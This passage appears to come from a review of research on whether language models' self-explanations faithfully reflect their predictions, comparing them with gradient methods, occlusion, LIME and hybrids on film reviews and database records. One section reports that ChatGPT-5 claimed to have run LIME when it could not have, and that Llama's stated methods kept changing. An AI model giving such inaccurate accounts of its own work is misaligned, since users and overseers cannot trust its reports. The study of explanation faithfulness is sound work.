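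If the model answers correctly, the researchers then ask it for words from the review that "show evidence for" the answer. As in the study by Randl and colleagues, this request comes too late to affect the prediction. But the researchers ask for evidence in the text, much as they would ask a human annotator, rather than for what influenced the model.

The message also limits how many words the model may list to the number that human annotators had marked in that review. In early trials without precise instructions, the model returned about 80 per cent of the tokens, while people had marked about 30 per cent. Masking such a long list would have a large effect, but the list would be nearly useless as an explanation. In the 2024 experiments, Llama 3.1 exceeded the limit 4 per cent of the time and Mistral 34 per cent.

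### What gradient-based methods compute

Brandl and Eberle compared these self-explanations with two gradient-based methods, a type that the 2023 study had to leave out. The simpler one, *Gradient×Input*, multiplies each of the numbers that represent a token inside the model by its gradient, then adds up the results. If e_ij is the j-th number for token i, and f is the output to be explained, the token's score is

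s_i = Σ_j e_ij · ∂f/∂e_ij

Here ∂f/∂e_ij is the gradient for that number. The score estimates how much f would fall if all the token's numbers shrank to zero, assuming f kept changing at the same rate. That assumption is usually wrong for a large model, because the rate changes as the numbers shrink. But the method is fast, since one backward pass gives a score for every token.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, divides the output among the tokens by working backwards one layer at a time. Each unit in the network passes its share back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and a value of 4, made up of contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 0.6 and 0.2. Some parts of a language model are not simple sums, so they need special rules. Brandl and Eberle used a different rule for Mistral than for the other models because it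 gave more faithful scores, which if anything should have helped LRP in the comparison.

In the 2026 version, masking the words a model had chosen reduced the gap between the right and wrong answers faster than masking the words ranked highest by either gradient-based method. One reason may be that the gradient-based methods often picked formatting tokens, such as line breaks and pieces of web addresses. The figures for this come from a second task, in which the models looked for signs of forced labour in news articles. These are the shares of formatting tokens for one of the signs, abuse of vulnerability:

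| Model | Human rationales | Self-explanations | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2.9% | 3.3% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 2.4% | 1.7% | 32.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.8% | 2.3% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 6.2% |

Formatting tokens make up about 12 per cent of the articles, which is the share a random draw would pick on average. LRP picked far more than that for Mistral, somewhat more for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and less for Gemma 3. The problem depends on the model, and it may be different for film-review sentences, which contain punctuation but no leftover web addresses.

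A token can seem like an odd explanation for a prediction and still be a faithful one. In the 2024 version, Brandl and Eberle found that the tokens with the highest LRP scores were usually in the instructions rather than in the text being classified. The instructions define which letter stands for which option, and a model can't answer correctly without that information, so it makes sense that those tokens matter. But people who ask why a review was classified as negative want an explanation based on what the review says.

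### How the order of the words affected the result

A self-explanation in this study is a set of words without scores, so the researchers needed another way to decide the order in which to mask the words. They used a greedy search, which repeatedly tries each remaining word and masks the one that reduces the gap most. For the gradient-based methods, the order had to come from the methods' own scores.

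This gives the self-explanations a large advantage early on. Suppose a model lists four words, and masking them independently reduces a gap of 0.9 by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In greedy order, the gap falls to 0.5 after one word and 0.3 after two. In the opposite order, it is 0.9 after one word and 0.8 after two, though both orders end at 0.2. A random order would reduce the gap to 0.725 after one word on average, so the greedy order more than doubles the first drop for the same list.

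Finding that order for a list of four words takes up to ten measurements. The order comes from those measurements, since the self-explanation gives the user only the words. When Brandl and Eberle masked the words in random order instead, the advantage over the gradient-based methods shrank. The greedy curves show how well a self-explanation works as a shortlist for further testing, while the random curves are a better measure of how faithful it is.

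The order of the words stops mattering once every word on the list is masked, so comparing whole sets of equal size would be fairer. The 2024 version nearly did this. It masked each explanation all at once and gave LRP as many tokens as the human annotators had marked. Self-explanations and LRP then did about equally well, and which did better depended on the task and the model. Llama 3.1's self-explanations covered 25 per cent of the tokens, against 29 per cent for the human rationales and therefore for LRP, which put the self-explanations at a slight disadvantage. The two versions differ in the models, the measure and the order, but the order alone could account for much of the improvement in the later results.

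### Agreement with people

The human rationales came from earlier annotation projects. For each of 263 English sentences, around eight people had marked the words that supported their label, and Brandl and Eberle used the average of their choices. Another 250 sentences, also translated into Danish and Italian, had two annotators per language.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would occur by chance:

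κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each mark six words in a 20-word sentence, and four of the words are the same. They agree on those four and on the 12 that neither marked, so the observed agreement is 0.8. Chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7², or 0.58, which gives a kappa of 0.52. This is typical of the 2026 version, where kappa between human rationales and self-explanations was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. In the 2024 experiments, LRP's agreement with people was often close to zero.

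The procedure probably raised the agreement between models and people. The prompt gave each model a maximum number of words to pick, based on the human count for the same sentence, and the researchers included only reviews that the model had classified correctly. They also acknowledge that the models' training data likely includes the treebank and might include the human rationales.

Agreement with human rationales measures plausibility, but the rationales can also help in judging faithfulness. In the 2024 version, masking the words people had marked affected the model's probability about as much as masking the words the model had picked. Since the annotators knew nothing about the model, this result gives no sign that the self-explanations draw on special knowledge of what the model did. They may be fairly faithful simply because the models and the annotators rely on the same words.

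Fayyaz and colleagues found a less favourable result for self-explanations on their claim and biography tasks, where attribution methods, including a gradient-based one, were more faithful than the words a model named when prompted. The size of any difference on the claim tasks is hard to interpret because the models mostly ignored the input. Still, the contrast suggests that film reviews are a favourable case for self-explanations.

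### Frontier models

Neither film-review study compares self-explanations with occlusion or LIME. Madsen and colleagues use no post-hoc methods, and Brandl and Eberle use only gradient-based ones. A gradient method was much weaker than occlusion and LIME in Zhou and Shah's tests on RoBERTa, so matching gradient methods is a lower standard than matching the occlusion and LIME baselines that Huang and colleagues used. No preprint since June 2025 appears to have repeated Huang and colleagues' film-review comparison on a frontier model.

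The nearest test from 2026 is *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, in which Teofili, Firmani and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B whether two database records described the same thing, such as the same camera. The models also scored how much each field or word contributed to their answer. The researchers then removed a growing share of the highest-scored items, from 10 to 90 per cent, and measured how quickly the accuracy of the matching (its F1 score) fell. They plotted F1 against the share removed and calculated the area under the curve, where a lower figure means a more faithful explanation.

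Self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, while the post-hoc methods scored below 0.1 except on an artificial stress test with over 200 fields per pair of records. The smallest average difference was 0.048, between ChatGPT-5's word scores after step-by-step reasoning and LEMON, a version of LIME adapted to records. The largest was 0.247, between Llama 3.1's self-explanations and CERTA. All the differences were statistically significant.

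LEMON computes its scores by hiding or replacing parts of a record, so a test that removes parts of a record is likely to favour it. That can't be the whole explanation, because CERTA, which copies in values from other records until the answer changes, also did well. The contrast with the rough tie in 2023 may come from the task. Which words matter in a record depends on what the other record contains, so a general sense of which words are important helps less than it does with reviews. The contrast may also come from the sample, since ten datasets can reveal differences that 100 sentences would not.

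Teofili and colleagues also asked each model how it had calculated its scores, and collected 20 answers per model. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas, though some of its answers described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude reported that it had not run LIME and had used a rough rule, giving positive scores to fields where the records differed and negative scores to fields where they matched. Llama's account changed from one record to the next. Claude's description was the most candid, but ChatGPT-5's scores were the most faithful, so a believable account of the method did not indicate a better explanation.

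Claude's faithfulness scores were also worse on incorrect answers, by 0.47 when the prompt contained no worked examples and by 0.09 when it contained ten. The other two models showed almost no difference. Both film-review studies considered only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so they could not have detected such a gap. A user trying to understand a mistake may therefore get a less faithful explanation than those studies suggest.

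## How far the explanations agree with one another

Occlusion, LIME and ChatGPT's self-explanations scored about the same on the deletion tests, but Huang and colleagues found that they differed a great deal in which words they ranked highest. The similar scores therefore don't show that one explanation could stand in for another.

### Measures of agreement

The comparison uses measures from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They asked 25 data scientists what counts as a disagreement between two explanations of one prediction. Twenty-one mentioned different top features, 19 opposite signs and 18 a different order among the top features. All but one said the scores are not comparable across methods, because a LIME coefficient and a gradient, for example, are in different units. The measures therefore use only the order and sign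 of the scores.

Four of them take the k features with the largest scores from each explanation, ignoring plus and minus signs:

| Measure | Share of the k features that |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | appear in both lists |
| Rank agreement | appear in both lists at the same position |
| Sign agreement | appear in both lists with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | appear in both lists with the same position and sign |

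The fifth, *rank correlation*, compares the order of a chosen set of n words. If d is the difference between a word's two positions, and no words tie, it is

r = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

Take an invented review, "A thin plot, but both leads give superb, funny performances", and two invented explanations of a positive prediction. These are the five highest-ranked words in each:

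| Position | Occlusion | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb, +0.40 | superb, +0.9 |
| 2 | but, +0.25 | funny, +0.7 |
| 3 | thin, −0.20 | thin, +0.5 |
| 4 | funny, +0.15 | performances, +0.3 |
| 5 | performances, +0.05 | but, +0.1 |

With k = 4, the lists share "superb", "thin" and "funny", so feature agreement is 0.75. "Superb" and "thin" are in the same positions in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.5. Sign agreement is also 0.5, because "superb" and "funny" have the same sign in both lists but "thin" does not. Only "superb" matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. The rank correlation across the five words is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. A writer could describe the two explanations as mostly agreeing or mostly disagreeing, depending on the measure.

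None of the four top-k measures corrects for chance. Two random lists of k words from an n-word text have an average feature agreement of k/n and an average rank agreement of 1/n. For the invented review, these averages are 0.4 and 0.1, so the 0.75 is less impressive than it looks. Low scores can be misleading too. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on a classifier of news sentences, using the top 11 of about 44 words. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. They rightly call this severe disagreement, but random lists would average only 0.02.

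Two explanations can share most of their top features but rank them very differently. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares LIME with SHAP on a credit-risk model. SHAP scores a feature by the average effect of adding it, across all possible orders of adding the features. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP, and the two rankings of the eight shared features showed no statistically significant agreement.

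### Similar scores, different words

Huang and colleagues report "high disagreement among every pair" of explanations, under both E-P and P-E, and do not single out any pair as closer than the rest. A top-k list has no scores, so feature agreement is the only one of the measures that suits it. For the 19-token "rhythms" review, ChatGPT's full P-E reply and its P-E top-k list shared two of their top three words, a feature agreement of 0.67.

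They found the disagreement surprising because the methods had scored so similarly on faithfulness. With older classifiers, they write, explanations that disagreed also differed widely in faithfulness, so the disagreement could be explained by some of them being worse. They credit this to Krishna and colleagues, who set out to measure agreement rather than faithfulness. The wide differences in faithfulness come from Zhou and Shah's tests on RoBERTa, so the contrast combines two studies that used different models and texts. Even without the contrast, it is fair to ask how methods can pick out different words and score equally well on faithfulness.

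Huang and colleagues raise the possibility that their tests could not tell good explanations from bad ones. The top-word flip rate shows how this could happen. Under E-P, only about 18 of the 100 reviews had any word whose removal alone could flip the label. In the other 82 or so, any choice of top word would have scored zero, so three methods could each name a different word and still tie. Under P-E, 86 reviews had no such word. Comprehensiveness is more sensitive because it also counts later deletions, but it too is less informative when predictions don't change.

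*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports a similar problem with single words in a different kind of test, which measures how much an explanation helps in predicting what Llama 3 will do. Naming the sentence that an attribution method ranked first raised exact-match accuracy by 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence. Explanations that named a single token did poorly whether the token was top-ranked or random. So a test may distinguish real attributions from random ones at the level of sentences but not at the level of words, where Huang and colleagues worked.

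Their other suggestion is that occlusion, LIME and self-explanation are all mediocre, and that some much more faithful explanation exists which disagrees with all three. Zhou and Shah searched for better rankings for RoBERTa and found some that beat LIME on comprehensiveness, and the scores under E-P, which were worse than a random ranking would get, leave room for improvement. But three poor methods wouldn't necessarily disagree, since they could all make the same mistakes. Their being poor only removes one reason to expect agreement, which is that methods close to a single, clearly best ranking would have to resemble one another.

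### Ties and signs

Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring procedure. ChatGPT's rounded scores leave many words tied, and Huang and colleagues broke ties at random. In the E-P reply for the Ford review, "wonderful" scores 1.0 and six words follow at 0.5 or −0.5, so a top-three list contains "wonderful" and two of the six chosen at random. Two lists drawn this way from the same reply would have an average feature agreement of 0.56 and an average rank agreement of 0.44. Another method's explanation is unlikely to agree with the reply more closely than that.

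Occlusion has a similar problem, since most of its scores were exactly zero. Suppose that removing one word of an 18-word review changes the prediction and removing any other word does nothing. Occlusion's top three words are then that word and two random ones. A self-explanation whose top three also included that word would have an average feature agreement of only 0.41 with occlusion, even though it included the only word with a nonzero occlusion score.

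Taken literally, the study's definitions can select different words for the agreement measures and the top-k deletion tests when some scores are negative. For agreement, Huang and colleagues adopted the definitions of Krishna and colleagues, which rank words by the absolute value of their scores. For the deletion tests, they took the words with the highest signed scores. In the E-P reply about the film whose star lies in a coma, "coma" has a score of −0.7, so it ranks second by absolute value but last by signed score.

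Ties cannot explain all of the disagreement, however. LIME's coefficients seldom tie, and Krishna and colleagues found plenty of disagreement between methods that give finely graded scores.

### More than one correct explanation

The explanations may also disagree because they measure different things. In the "not bad" example, occlusion and a linear fit gave "bad" opposite signs. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) explores this further with invented sentiment models simple enough for anyone to see exactly how they work. One returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good". If not, it returns 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 if it contains neither. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", it returns 0.9.

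One correct explanation is {"very", "good"}. This is a *minimal sufficient subset*, a set of words that produces the same prediction by itself and contains no smaller set that does. But if "good" were missing, the model would rely on "nice" and ignore "very", which makes "nice" look more important than "very". Shapley values, the averages that SHAP estimates, reflect this. The table adds scores from occlusion and from a linear fit that weights every combination of words equally:

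| Word | In the minimal sufficient subset | Occlusion | Linear fit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | yes | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.417 |
| very | yes | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| nice | no | 0 | 0.375 | 0.367 |

The top two words are "good" and "very" under occlusion and "good" and "nice" under the linear fit, so feature agreement is 0.5. The methods differ here because they measure different effects, as with "not bad", and neither has made an error.

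Deletion tests do not settle which explanation is better. Among these three words, occlusion's order is "good", "very", "nice", with the first two tied. Deleting them in that order gives a comprehensiveness of 0.325, against 0.5 for the linear fit's order, and higher is better. On sufficiency, where lower is better, occlusion's order scores 0.30 and the linear fit's scores 0.35. The example thus reproduces the pattern that puzzled Huang and colleagues, in which the explanations pick out different words and neither is clearly better. This happens even though the model is fully known and both explanations are right.

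Even a single definition of importance sometimes allows several answers. Another of the invented models scores the taste of a beer. It gives "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6, and either {"Tastes", "good"} or {"Tastes", "refreshing"} is enough for that score. Two explanations could each name a different one of these sets and share only half their words. Many methods return only one sufficient set, as Camburu and colleagues point out, so readers can't tell that another exists. Film reviews often repeat their verdict, as the Ned Kelly review did, so they probably often have more than one sufficient set.

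How much of ChatGPT's disagreement comes from this is unknown. Camburu and colleagues defend their toy models on the grounds that neural networks do sometimes rely on simple combinations of words, but nobody has established what rules ChatGPT followed. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, provide some indirect evidence by applying the same methods to two classifiers. One was an LSTM, an older design that reads words in sequence, and the other was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two explanations put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. (It is 0.2 for the five words in the invented review.)

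These are the averages for LIME and Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, over 500 texts from each dataset:

| Dataset | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review treebank | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.65 | 0.11 |

The two classifiers were about equally accurate, so a difference in accuracy does not explain the drop in agreement. Methods may disagree more on a more complex model because several different explanations can be correct, or because the methods make more errors. Either way, even lower agreement on a model as large as ChatGPT would not be surprising.

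### What people mark and what gradients mark

Randl and colleagues asked instead whether self-explanations are more similar to human annotations or to scores computed from the model's internals. They tested Gemma 1.1 (2 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on 200 snippets from film reviews, half of them positive. Each snippet was one to three sentences long and contained at least one phrase that annotators had marked as important. Llama 3 classified the snippets with an F1 score of 0.95.

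After each prediction, the model named the phrases that had influenced it most, as many as the annotators had marked. The researchers then scored every token with three internal methods. The first was Gradient×Input. The second multiplied the attention weights in the last layer, which control how much each token draws on the others, by their gradients. The third, which the researchers devised, estimated how far the input would have to change to produce a given change in the output. To compare the model's phrases with these scores, the researchers gave each token in a chosen phrase a score of 1 and the rest almost 0. They then computed the correlation between each pair of explanations for each text.

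The models' phrases correlated with the human annotations to varying degrees, from an exact match on some snippets to no overlap on others. Neither the models' phrases nor the human annotations correlated with any of the three internal methods.

The difference in format explains some of this disagreement. If a person marks ten tokens of a 70-token snippet and a gradient method puts all its weight on one of those ten, the correlation is only about 0.3, even though the method has found the right phrase. The smallest model's gradients were also close to zero, so its scores may be little more than noise. Neither problem explains why the larger models' correlations vanished on film reviews but not on a second task.

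On that task, the models read the titles of food recalls and named the type of hazard. As before, the models' phrases correlated with human annotations, but this time they also correlated with Gradient×Input in all three models. Only one or two words matter in such a title, such as "salmonella". Randl and colleagues argue that the phrases and the gradients probably matched because both picked out the obvious word, without any direct link between them. The evidence in a review is spread over the whole text, so there is no obvious word for both to pick out.

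Randl and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the film reviews, masking tokens a fifth at a time. For the two larger models, the human annotations were among the most faithful explanations. They did at least as well as the phrases the models chose, even though the annotators had never seen the models. The models' phrases did about as well as the internal methods. The test was weak, since masking the entire text changed the label only half the time. Randl and colleagues conclude that self-explanations are faithful to the extent that they mimic human assessment.

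In their follow-up study, *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) examined models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. They again found that self-explanations largely correlate with human judgement without fully following the model's decision process. They call the phrases a model picks out its "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

It seems reasonable to call a self-explanation a guess, but the deletion test suggests that the words people mark do affect these models' predictions, so a model that reproduces the human choice will often name words that mattered. The kappa scores between human rationales and self-explanations are compatible with this account. Gradient and attention scores are not an exact record of the decision either. Randl and colleagues note that such methods often give high scores to punctuation, which a model needs to parse a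 sentence but which may have little to do with the sentiment.

The resemblance becomes a problem when a model relies on something people would not mention, such as the "7/10" that determined the prediction in Ross and colleagues' example. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) describes a possible case involving financial tables. The language models' self-reports listed some features as raising the prediction when SHAP showed a strong downward effect. Asking for rationales raised agreement only modestly, from 50.0 to 57.2 per cent on average for Gemma-2-9B. The paper attributes the mistakes to what the feature names suggest, which would mean that the self-reports describe what a column with such a name ought to do. However, SHAP is itself an approximation and may have been wrong in places.

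An explanation's resemblance to human explanations is not evidence for or against its faithfulness. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models wrote edits that changed their own decisions more often and also more closely matched the evidence people had marked. But when a prompt guided the models through a rationale first, the edits became more human-like and less faithful.

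### What disagreement can show

For several years, researchers treated agreement between explanation methods as a test of faithfulness. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) traces the idea to Jain and Wallace, who argued in 2019 that a faithful method should agree closely with other methods. ChatGPT's self-explanations, occlusion and LIME all fail this test.

Neely and colleagues reject agreement between explanations as a standard for judging them. They argue that it assumes a single ideal ranking of words by importance, when a ranking captures so little of a model's behaviour that many equally faithful ones may exist. In sentiment analysis, a few strong words usually stand out, but even human annotators would struggle to rank the rest. Applied consistently, the standard would also mean that at most one of the methods they tested was close to the truth about DistilBERT, and there would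 be no way to tell which.

*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) makes a more cautious case for agreement as a proxy for faithfulness, because the methods it regards as less faithful agreed poorly with others, even compared with a nearly random baseline. It adds that some methods correlate by design. For example, Neely and colleagues found a τ of 0.97 between Integrated Gradients and a SHAP method built on it, for the LSTM on the film-review treebank, so agreement between those two is not independent evidence.

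Randl and colleagues suspect that the ambiguous results for ChatGPT come from the small sample. The sample size is a good reason to doubt that the methods are equally faithful, but a weaker reason to doubt that their explanations disagree, since a hundred reviews are enough to show that two methods usually select different words.

Disagreement between explanations matters to someone who has to choose one. Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

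They would have had a better chance if each explanation had come with a definite claim. Suppose the invented model that prefers "very good" to "nice" also wrote a self-explanation that listed "nice". The explanation is false if it means that removing "nice" would lower the score, because occlusion gave "nice" a score of zero. But it is true if it means that "nice" would support a high score if "very good" were not there, and occlusion's score doesn't test that claim.

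## What each explanation costs and what the extra queries buy

A self-explanation takes one query, because ChatGPT writes it in the same reply as the label. For an average review of 18 words, occlusion takes about 19 queries, one for the full text and one for each deleted word. LIME took 183 queries as Huang and colleagues ran it, and would have taken 5,000 with the software's default setting.

The paper reports that one LIME explanation took about 20 minutes, at 6.6 seconds per query. At that rate, LIME's default number of queries would have taken nine hours for a single sentence. The paper also reports half an hour per sentence for the full set of experiments, which is too short to run LIME under both E-P and P-E. Either the half-hour covers only one prompt or some of the queries ran in parallel. Because LIME's queries are independent, a user can send them all at once if the provider allows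 enough simultaneous requests, so money is a harder limit than time.

### The price of one sentence

By a rough count, the E-P prompt and an average review come to 350 tokens. The reply comes to 170, and the list of word scores takes up 160 of those. In November 2026 the price list on OpenAI's *Flagship models* page gave $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, and four times as much for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier 2026 list from OpenAI gave $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its flagship models. A self-explanation from Sol would then cost 350 × $2/1,000,000 + 170 × $10/1,000,000, or $0.0024. These are the estimates for all the methods under E-P:

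| Method | Queries | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 1 | $0.0001 | $0.0024 | $0.01 |
| Occlusion | 19 | $0.002 | $0.04 | $0.18 |
| LIME, as run in 2023 | 183 | $0.014 | $0.29 | $1.16 |
| LIME, software default | 5,000 | $0.40 | $7.90 | $31.60 |

A LIME query costs less than a self-explanation because LIME removes half the words from a text on average, so the model writes a shorter list of scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same rates as Astra's, so the costs would be similar, apart from differences in how the two models split text into tokens.

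The estimates assume that the model answers without hidden reasoning. If it wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and the provider charged for them as output, the 183 queries would cost another 92 cents on Sol.

OpenAI charges 40 per cent less for background requests that can wait up to eight hours. Under P-E, the user can also save money by stopping each reply once the label and confidence are complete, which would bring LIME on Sol down to about 14 cents. Under E-P, the scores come first, so the user has to pay for all 183 lists.

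A self-explanation is not quite free either. The list of scores accounts for two-thirds of its price, and a prompt that asked only for a label and a confidence would cost about a fifth as much. Asking for an explanation also lowered ChatGPT's accuracy in 2023, from 92 correct labels to 88 or 85. To make the comparison fair, Huang and colleagues had to run occlusion and LIME on the less accurate classifiers that produced the self-explanations. A user who doesn't need a self-explanation could instead run LIME on the label-only classifier, which was more accurate. This would cost about 8 cents per sentence on Sol.

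Checking a self-explanation requires extra queries. For an 18-token review, measuring comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion rank correlation takes about 50, well over twice as many as occlusion. A quick check that deletes all the top-ranked words at once takes only one more query, but it does not test their order.

### What more queries can improve

In 2023, LIME's 183 queries gave it little advantage over self-explanation. LIME was noticeably ahead only in the test that deletes the top fifth of the words together, and even that lead was uncertain with 100 reviews. LIME may have gained so little because 183 queries were too few.

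Ten altered texts per word is a common rule of thumb, according to Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*. They trace it to a 1996 simulation study of logistic regression in epidemiology, which is a different problem from ranking the words of a review. A rough calculation shows the difficulty. When each word is missing from about half the texts, the standard error of its coefficient is approximately

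2σ/√n

where n is the number of texts and σ is the typical error of the linear model on one text. (This ignores LIME's closeness weights.) If σ is 0.2, which is a guess, the standard error is 0.03 with 183 texts and 0.006 with 5,000. Suppose that a review's prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when all 18 words are gone. The average word then accounts for a drop of only 0.02, which is less than the standard error with 183 texts. LIME could still find one or two strong words, but the order of the others would be mostly noise. Some variants of LIME estimate the number of texts a stable explanation needs instead of fixing it in advance. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the variants, lists S-LIME as one of these.

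More texts reduce this kind of error, but they cannot make a linear model fit a classifier that isn't linear. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *ProxySPEX*, using a DistilBERT classifier on IMDb reviews of 256 to 512 words and masking words instead of deleting them. For a review of n words they tried between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n altered texts, which would be 150 to 600 for an 18-word sentence. They tested how well each explanation predicted the classifier's output on 1,000 further texts. The linear model's predictions stopped improving as they added altered texts, because the model gives each word the same effect whatever the other words are.

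Their own method kept improving. It fits a series of small decision trees to the predictions, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree can check first for "not" and then for "bad", so it can represent the effect of the pair. Butler and colleagues then convert the trees into scores for single words and combinations. The method worked with about a tenth of the queries that an earlier method for finding combinations needed, partly because a combination that matters usually contains smaller combinations that also matter.

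Long texts still require many queries, with even the smallest setting using 4,096 for a 256-word review. The result is also harder to read than a list of words, because matching the accuracy of the full set takes about 200 scores, many of them for combinations of words. For an 18-word sentence, running LIME with 5,000 queries gives a precise estimate of the best linear approximation, but that approximation may still describe the classifier poorly.

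### A task where the extra queries paid off

The strongest evidence that extra queries can make explanations more faithful comes from Teofili and colleagues, who studied matching database records rather than sentiment. Post-hoc methods scored below 0.1 (lower is better), except on the artificial stress test, while self-explanations scored 0.13 to 0.32.

Each score is the area under a curve of F1 as the researchers removed 10 to 90 per cent of the items. If the area is not rescaled, 0.32 means an average F1 of 0.4 over that range, and 0.1 means an average of 0.125. F1 falls to zero if a model answers "no match" for every pair, even though many of those answers would be correct. A low area may therefore mean mainly that the model stopped finding matches once the shared details were gone. The study does not report a random ranking, which would have shown how quickly F1 falls when items are removed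 in no particular order. The methods can still be compared with each other, because the researchers tested them all in the same way.

The researchers asked ChatGPT-5, Claude and Llama for self-explanations in three ways:

| Prompt | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Only a description of the task and of the explanations wanted |
| Chain-of-thought | A request to reason step by step before answering |
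| In-context learning | Ten worked examples with explanations, half of them matches |

Changing the prompt often changed which fields a model ranked highest. Kendall's τ between the rankings was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Without ties, a τ of 0.6 means that two rankings put 80 per cent of the pairs of fields in the same order. Huang and colleagues pointed out that each prompt creates a slightly different classifier, so two different rankings could each be right about their own classifier. But it would be surprising if the evidence for a match changed so much when the records stayed the same.

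Prompts with worked examples generally gave the most faithful explanations. The gain over zero-shot prompts was clearest when ChatGPT-5 and Llama scored whole fields, and it mostly disappeared when they scored single words. The choice of prompt hardly mattered for Claude. Adding examples helped only slightly more than asking for step-by-step reasoning, and no prompt matched the post-hoc methods. The gain from examples is still notable because ChatGPT copied scores from its examples in 2023.

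The self-explanations were also inconsistent between levels of detail. When the researchers averaged a model's word scores within each field and compared the averages with the scores it gave to the fields themselves, the correlation was often close to zero. Extra queries raised the correlation only a little. CERTA, one of the post-hoc methods, averaged a τ of 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude.

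None of the prompts told the models how to calculate their scores, because the researchers wanted to study what models do without instructions. Llama gave different accounts of its method, including word-embedding similarity, overlap between words, and giving every field a zero. ChatGPT-5 claimed to have run LIME, but it can't have, because LIME needs a separate prediction for each altered record and the model had written a single reply. Teofili and colleagues see this inability to carry out a proper procedure as a root cause of the unfaithful scores. That conclusion seems premature, because a model could know which fields had influenced it without running any algorithm, and its scores could be accurate even if its description of its method were false.

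### Letting the self-explanation choose what to test

Teofili and colleagues also propose a hybrid called Ellmer, in which self-explanations decide which features a post-hoc method will examine. It works like this:

1. Ask the model for a prediction and feature scores with each of the three prompts.
2. Take the k highest-scored features from each reply. For words, k starts at 5, and for fields it starts at half the number of fields.
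3. Count how many of the three lists each feature appears in, and keep the k most frequent.
4. Add up the scores of the features kept. If the total is below 0.5, increase k and repeat until it reaches 0.5 or every feature is included.
5. Run CERTA or LEMON on these features alone and leave the rest of the record unchanged.

The hybrid built on CERTA came within 0.01 of CERTA's faithfulness score on average. Across all the tests, full post-hoc methods kept a small but statistically significant lead over the hybrids. The paper's abstract puts the hybrids' saving at up to a factor of 10, while its results section reports 10 to 100 times fewer tokens. The lower figure is safer for planning a budget.

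Unreliable explanations can still guide a reliable method because the hybrid only needs the model to include the important features somewhere in its lists, not to score them correctly. Brandl and Eberle's greedy search made similar use of self-explanations on film reviews, taking the words from the model and using measurements to order them.

The paper tested only records, but a short review can illustrate the saving. For an 18-word review, three self-explanations might leave five words to test. A researcher could try all 32 combinations of those words being present or absent, which would avoid sampling error. With the three opening queries, the total would be 35 queries, compared with 183 for LIME in 2023, and the cost on Sol would be about 8 cents instead of 29. The saving is less than fourfold because the review is so short, and it should be much larger for the camera records, which averaged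 229 tokens each.

The hybrid never tests a feature that is missing from all three lists. With the "7/10" review that Ross and colleagues edited, it might measure the effect of the praise precisely and miss the rating. Agreement across prompts doesn't rule this out, because all three lists could reflect the same human idea of what matters in a review. Also, if a review condemns a film ten times and the hybrid varies only five of the phrases, the other five may keep the prediction unchanged and make the tested ones look irrelevant. Adding a few randomly chosen words to the shortlist would be a safeguard that takes few extra queries.

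### Why the result differs from the 2023 tie

The task and the larger amount of data explain some of the difference, but the post-hoc methods in 2023 also had unusually little information to use, because ChatGPT's stated confidence under E-P seldom changed when a word was removed. Hundreds of queries add little if they return the same number. All three methods also did worse there than a random ranking should, so the tie is better evidence that occlusion and LIME failed than that the self-explanations succeeded.

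Methods that alter the input suit records better than film reviews. Changing a model number can reverse the answer to whether two cameras match, but a review often repeats its verdict, so changing one word may not reverse the prediction. CERTA, which was designed for records, copies in real values from other records, so the altered texts still look like records, whereas LIME in 2023 sent ChatGPT sentences with half their words missing.

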